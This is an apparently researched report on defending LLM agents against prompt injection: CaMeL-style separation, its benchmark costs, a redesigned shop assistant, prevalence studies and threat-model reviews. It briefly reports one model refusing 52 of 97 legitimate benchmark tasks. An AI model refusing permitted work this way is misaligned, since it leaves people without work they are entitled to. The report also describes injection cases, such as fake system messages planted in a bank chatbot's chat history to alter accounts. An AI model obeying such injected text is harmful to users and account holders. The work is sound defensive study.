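| MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| MultiAgentDojo, Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| MultiAgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

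An owner should expect a noticeable performance loss from multi-CaMeL, even with a strong model. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss modest for the strongest models, which is true of Fable 5 on those 45 tasks and arguably of GPT-5.5 on AssetOpsBench. But GPT-5.5 lost more than 20 percentage points on MultiAgentDojo, and Fable 5 lost as much on AssetOpsBench.

Most failures happened because the program was complete before the agent read any data. An ordinary agent can make another tool call if a result shows it needs one, but CaMeL can only follow steps already in the program. The privileged model also needs each tool's output format in advance, so the researchers had to add it to the tool descriptions.

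These tests ran without security policies, which can reduce task completion more than the separation itself does. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policies halved the number of tasks it completed. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents completed 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks under a strict information-flow policy, 62.5% under a policy that set rules for individual actions and their arguments, and 83.7% with only AgentDojo's built-in defense. If a design that uses separation completes few tasks under one strict policy, the cause may therefore be the policy rather than the design.

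Separation also takes more tokens and time:

| System | Benchmark and model | Tokens compared with no defense | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo under attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.6 times the input, 28 times the output | 165 seconds, up from 11 |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo under attack, Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 times the input, 6.9 times the output | 105 seconds, up from 14 |
| CaMeL adapted to operate a computer | OSWorld, GPT-5 as planner | 1.6 times the input, 35 times the output | |
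| Tool-Guard | AgentDojo without attacks | 1.45 times the total | About 3.7 times as long |

The first two rows come from *AttriGuard* (2026). Both models are old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. The Gemini comparison may understate the overhead, because the undefended model used extra tokens on the attackers' tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing a long program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model repeatedly. Newer models may make fewer errors, but they still have to write the program.

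*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to operating a computer. Its plans are long because they must cover every screen that might appear. Tool-Guard, from *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), has lower overhead but offers a different kind of protection, because it plans in isolation to resist poisoned tool descriptions.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) predicts that the overhead of such systems will fall. Developers could reduce it by running planning steps in parallel with other work, or by training a model to plan without long instructions.

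### The shop assistant redesigned

The shop's original assistant put nearly everything into one context window per session, along with every tool. A gatekeeper and two small readers can replace it:

| Context window | Contents | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before: chat | System prompt, customer's messages, help articles, product reviews, the customer's orders with delivery notes, shared memory notes | Refund any order, email anyone, save shared notes |
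| Before: email | System prompt, a stranger's email, help articles, product reviews, any order the email mentions, shared memory notes | Refund any order, email anyone, save shared notes |
| After: customer chat | System prompt, customer's messages, help articles, the customer's order numbers, products and dates, preferred language, placeholders for review results | Request a refund, request review results, set the language |
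| After: review reader | One review and a fixed list of qualities | None |
| After: email sorter | One email and a fixed list of subjects | None |

When a customer asks for a refund, the chat model selects an order. Code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and qualifies for a refund, then shows a confirmation button.

For reviews, the shop can follow the product recommender that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. A separate model call reads each review and marks qualities such as "easy to use" or "good price". Code adds up the marks and shows the totals to the customer. A malicious review can make its own marks wrong but can't affect how the model reads the other reviews.

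The email sorter returns a subject and an order number. If the order exists, code sends a prewritten reply with a login link to the address on the order. An employee handles everything else. Delivery notes go to the courier without entering any context window, and the chat displays text without loading outside images. Reviews, emails and delivery notes therefore no longer have a path to the refund tool.

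Several weaknesses remain:

- A competitor with 50 accounts can still post 50 false reviews and change the totals.
- A stranger who knows an order number can make the shop send its owner unwanted replies, so the shop needs a limit on these.
- A customer may paste text from a malicious website into the chat. That text could lead the model to request an unwanted refund, though only for the customer's own qualifying orders.
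- If the shop later lets suppliers write help articles, their text will enter the context window that has the refund tool. Outside sellers could do the same through product names.

The assistant is also less helpful, because a customer can't find out whether reviewers consider a kettle noisy unless noise is on the list. The shop could let the reader write a free-form summary, then show it to the customer as plain text and keep only a placeholder in the chat model's context window. But if the customer then asks whether the noise would wake a baby, the chat model can't answer because it has only the placeholder. The application would have to send that question back to the reader.

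For customer service, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an even stricter design that accepts only requests similar to those on an approved list. This would suit a shop whose customers mostly ask about deliveries and returns, but it would reject reasonable questions that nobody foresaw.

### Structural guarantees or trained resistance

Security specialists disagree about whether this loss of usefulness is worth accepting. Supporters of structural guarantees focus on the attacks that still succeed. Brauchler says there is no secure way to show a model untrusted data and also trust its output. Willison writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the remaining 1%. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect better models and detectors to help but not to provide guarantees. They compare the problem with image recognition, where researchers have studied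 images designed to fool models for more than a decade without solving the problem.

The argument for trained resistance with layered filters is that they let an agent change its plan when it reads something unexpected. A stricter design would prevent some of the agent's tasks, and an owner can weigh that loss against the small risk that remains with filters.

Some recent results support this view. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacked runs without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL made the model less useful and prevented no successful attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes an authorization gateway, tested two 2026 models on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks. Both models resisted every attack without a defense. Adding a strict list of permitted payments reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because the list blocked a legitimate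 first payment to a new recipient.

Twenty pairs with one kind of attack are weak evidence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark. Attackers who adapt have broken every leading model in large competitions. But structural guarantees are also limited, because they cover only the paths that the system tracks. The leaks in CaMeL's tags and the attack on the team of agents both went through untracked paths.

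Which approach is practical often depends on the task. If the user's request already determines the steps, as with a refund, a hotel booking or a message to a known person, separation removes little that the user would miss. People disagree more sharply about tasks where each result determines the next step, such as fixing a program, researching a question on the web or doing what an email asks. A coding agent that could read outside code only as a list of short function names would lose the explanations and examples programmers rely on.

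*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a compromise in which the quarantined side sends the privileged agent a restricted version of what it has read. The privileged agent can then adapt its plan, but the quarantined side has to select the details that matter for the next decision and may leave out something important.

For open-ended work, trained resistance and filters are currently more practical than separation, if the agent works in a sandbox and holds only credentials whose misuse its owner can tolerate. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders justify separation even if the model has passed every test. One product can use both approaches. For example, a coding agent could read freely inside its sandbox, while a separate program publishes its work only to the repository the user named at the start.

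## How common the flaws are and what reviews miss

The available evidence doesn't show what share of assistants have each of these flaws. It consists of testers' accounts of their own work, a study of published vulnerabilities and a review of research papers, with different things counted in each.

### What testers report

In October 2025, a team at NVIDIA published its three most significant findings from testing dozens of applications. They concern model-written code, retrieval permissions and displayed output. The team calls all three flaws common and impactful, but it doesn't say how many applications had each one or assess frequency separately from impact.

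Brauchler, who blames mistaken assumptions about how the parts interact, gives no counts for NCC Group's dozens of assessments either.

Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, describe a single case from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. Mandiant's testers took control of a database server through an exposed interface in a bank's unreleased chatbot. The application also accepted chat history sent from the customer's side of the connection, so the testers added fake system messages to it. The model treated these messages as genuine and let the testers make unauthorized changes to accounts.

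The bank's server trusted a record that the customer could rewrite, a design flaw the IEEE workshop had warned about in 2014. Daniels and Muneer recommend a cryptographic signature that reveals any edit, and code that rejects system messages arriving from the user interface. The bank could also keep the record on its own server. Either way, the account function needs its own permission check.

NCC Group and Mandiant sell security assessments, so they benefit if readers believe these flaws are common. NVIDIA has less to gain, though its post promotes its own course on attacks against machine learning.

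### What published advisories show

GitHub publishes advisories about vulnerabilities in open-source packages. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models and found 295. They excluded 35 that affected unrelated packages and drew 100 at random from the rest. Two people then independently assigned each sampled advisory to one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list, with substantial agreement.

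Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding weakness specific to language models. Among all 295 advisories, the most frequent weaknesses were code injection (24), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22), which means loading stored data in a way that can run an attacker's code.

The difference was in how attackers could reach the mistakes. Eighteen of the 100 advisories involved prompt injection, and 13 of those also involved excessive agency, unsafe handling of the model's output, or both. In one advisory, an attacker's text could influence the arguments of a tool call, which the application then passed on for execution. GitHub's records list the package, the severity and the coding weakness, but not whether a model was involved, so the researchers had to work that out by reading.

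These figures cover packages, but many design flaws exist only in finished applications. If the shop's assistant could refund any order, that flaw would not appear in any advisory, because the shop's code is private. The sample also favors some categories. Supply chain risks were the most common, with 44 advisories, but a list of flaws in packages that other software depends on is bound to contain many of them.

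### What researchers study

Hossain and colleagues screened 743 records and kept 85 papers on agent security published from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 56 (66%) covered attacks on an agent's input, such as prompt injection, and only 4 (4.7%) covered its actions, such as misused tools or code that escapes a sandbox.

Hossain and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to convenience. Researchers can often test prompt injection with only access to a model, but to study tool misuse they have to build a working agent. The percentages therefore measure researchers' attention. Hossain and colleagues conclude that this attention doesn't match real-world risk. This is plausible because an agent does most of its damage by acting, but the review includes no measurement of real-world risk.

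### Why the figures don't add up to a rate

Calculating a prevalence rate requires the number of flawed applications and the total number examined. NVIDIA and NCC Group give only a rough total, and Mandiant gives neither number. The other two studies count advisories and papers rather than applications. A flaw in a package used by a thousand companies may produce one advisory, but the same flaw produces none if it occurs in a thousand private applications.

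The tested applications aren't a random sample either. Companies choose to have their products assessed, and those that do may be more careful than average or have riskier products. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which effect is larger or whether two firms tested the same product.

NVIDIA and OWASP also categorize flaws differently. NVIDIA's finding about retrieval stores covers both unauthorized reading and planted text, which OWASP would put under separate headings. The table below therefore matches their categories only roughly.

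| Flaw family | Testers who describe it | Advisories, of 100 (Shifat and colleagues) | Papers, of 85 (Hossain and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that steers the model | NVIDIA, Brauchler, Daniels and Muneer | 18 | 36 |
| Too much authority | Brauchler, Daniels and Muneer | 20 | 4 on all kinds of action |
| Output that code runs or a browser displays | NVIDIA | 12 | 3 on code injection |
| Poisoned or badly protected stores | NVIDIA | 8 | 3 on poisoned memory or documents |
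| Vulnerable packages and ordinary software flaws | Daniels and Muneer | 44 on supply chain | Not a category |
| No limit on use of resources | None | 17 | Not a category |

A blank entry in the testers' column is weak evidence that a flaw is rare, because a team that publishes only its top three findings omits the rest.

The flaw that the sources report most consistently is untrusted text reaching a component that can take actions. NVIDIA's testers used this flaw to run code, Mandiant's used it to change bank accounts, and it appears in most of the prompt injection advisories. The testers worked on different systems, so one careless developer is unlikely to explain the pattern. The sources are slightly less independent than they look, because people in this field read one another's reports and use OWASP's vocabulary.

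### Whether OWASP's rankings measure frequency

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications as a taxonomy developed by security practitioners. The order of the list reflects the practitioners' judgment of what matters, which may not match how often each flaw occurs.

The order is different in Shifat and colleagues' sample of 100 advisories. Excessive agency is sixth on OWASP's 2025 list but second in the sample. Uncontrolled use of resources is last on the list but tied for fourth in the sample. System prompt leakage is seventh on the list, and none of the advisories involved it. A secret in one company's system prompt is a flaw in that company's application and would rarely lead to an advisory about a package, so its absence from the sample doesn't prove OWASP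 wrong.

OWASP checked its 2026 edition against real incidents, which is better evidence than opinion alone, but incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Practitioners also compiled OWASP's separate 2026 list for agentic applications, and its order is best treated as expert opinion too. Both lists help reviewers check that they haven't missed a category. The shop should use its own matrix to decide what to repair first, because a flaw that is rare elsewhere may be the one a stranger can exploit by email.

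### How much reviewers find

The best evidence about reviewers comes from experiments on conventional systems. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had ten teams of master's students apply STRIDE to an online publishing system, then compared the teams' findings with a catalogue of threats that applied to the system. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but a team identified only 36% of the threats it should have found.

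Three of the teams examined the same part of the system and found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more, and the students didn't seem to realize how much they had missed.

Specific questions may help reviewers find design flaws. In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws*, Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) gave six master's and doctoral students a catalogue of 19 design flaws, with yes-or-no questions for detecting each. The students inspected a home-monitoring system that contained 48 known flaws and found 50.4% of them on average, with individual results ranging from 40% to 64%. Only about two of each student's reports were wrong. In a quarter of the cases, including both found and missed flaws, the student had noted that the documentation lacked necessary information. This finding supports asking for code, credentials and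 logs before a review starts.

Professionals may do better than students, but there is less evidence about them. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), two industrial teams analyzed the same system with different versions of STRIDE. One team documented 27 threats and the other 13, with four high-priority threats in common. Neither list contained an incorrect threat, but 15 entries on the longer one lacked enough detail to judge. The team with the shorter list used a version designed to list fewer threats, which may explain much of the difference. Some experiments don't measure missed threats. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), for example, counted only correct and incorrect ones.

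These results all suggest that the flaws a reviewer reports are usually real, but the list is usually incomplete. A company can get a fuller list by having two people review the design separately and then combine their findings. If each finds half the flaws and their omissions are unrelated, together they find three quarters. In practice they will probably find fewer, because both are likely to overlook the obscure ones.

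Methods designed for AI systems also have gaps. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three of them to a real product that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports. Nine of the ten risk categories on OWASP's 2025 list could apply to the product. Two methods covered four of the nine. The third covered three and missed prompt injection, even though the product reads email from strangers. None of the methods identified excessive agency, supply chain risks or unsafe handling of the model's output.

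The researchers applied the methods themselves, to one system, and had to interpret some threats to match them to OWASP's categories. But a company could easily make the same mistake of choosing one method and assuming it covers everything. The source-sink matrix would have revealed the missing prompt injection, because incoming email would have had its own row.

### Language models as reviewers

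Language models could make it cheaper to run several reviews. The evidence so far supports using them to suggest threats, but not relying on them to find every threat.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting already described threats into STRIDE's categories, which is a different task from finding threats. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Models with extra training in telecommunications or security did not consistently beat general ones.

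*AegisShield* (2025) used 15 case studies to test a tool that generates threat descriptions. It counted a description as a match if its wording was similar enough to a reference. In the five weakest cases, 63–86% of the batches contained at least one match. This test is lenient because a batch with one match could still omit most of the important threats.

The most detailed figures concern bugs in code. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran 24 configurations twice each. Depending on the model, 35–83% of the confirmed security problems from a pair of runs appeared in both. All the runs together found 265 problems, 38 of which came from one model alone. The best configuration found 160 (60.4%), but its true share is probably lower because the 265 exclude any that every model missed.

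Design flaws may be harder for models to find than bugs, because finding them depends on knowing what the owner meant to allow. As with bugs, one run probably turns up only some of the flaws a model can find. The shop could run several models more than once on its diagram and tool definitions, then have a person check each suggestion against the code.

### What a one-time review can't cover

Even a thorough review describes a system only as it was at the time of the review. Suppose the shop redesigns its assistant and passes a review in March. In April a developer adds a tool that issues discount codes. In May the marketing team lets suppliers write help articles, and the model's provider replaces the underlying model. In June an employee uses an automation service to forward warehouse email into the assistant's document store and tells nobody. The March report is now wrong in four places,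 although each person probably thought their change was routine.

Replacing the model matters less than the other changes if ordinary code checks every refund. A new model changes how often an injection succeeds, so the replacement matters most where the owner has knowingly relied on the model to resist injections. The same is true of editing the system prompt, unless the edit adds a secret or an access rule that belongs in code.

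Undocumented connections are the hardest to catch because nobody tells the reviewer about them. A reviewer can look for them by comparing the diagram with the credentials in use, the network connections leaving the servers and the tool calls in the logs. Permissions on the original documents can also change when the application doesn't, so a retrieval store that was safe at launch may later expose private files.

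### When to review again

A full review after every edit would be impractical. In interviews about threat modeling published by the Netherlands' NCSC (2025), organizations preferred pragmatic techniques to rigorous processes. A sensible rule is to repeat only the part of the review that a change affects:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or wider permissions for an existing one | The tool's column in the source-sink matrix, and handwritten calls that it should refuse |
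| A new source of text, or new people who can write to an existing source | The source's row in the matrix |
| A new model, filter or model setting | The attack trials, wherever the owner has accepted some risk from injection |
| An edited system prompt | A check for secrets and access rules, then the attack trials |
| A new version of a third-party tool or its description | The approval of that tool |
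| New memory, or a new link between agents | The path of each label from the original author to the final action |
| A change to the sandbox, network or accounts | The isolation tests and the list of what each account can reach |
| An incident, or a connection missing from the diagram | The whole map, since other parts of it may also be wrong |

Developers can automate some of these checks. The shop could run its handwritten refund calls before every release and block the release if the application accepts any of them. It could also have the release process flag every edit to a tool definition for review, so that the review doesn't depend on the developer recognizing that the edit affects security.

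Scheduled reviews are still necessary for changes outside the release process, such as a supplier's update or someone sharing a folder with the whole company. How often to hold them is a matter of judgment. Once a year may be enough for the library's chatbot, which only displays opening hours. An agent that can move money and gains a new connection every month needs reviews far more often, preferably with a different reviewer from the last time.
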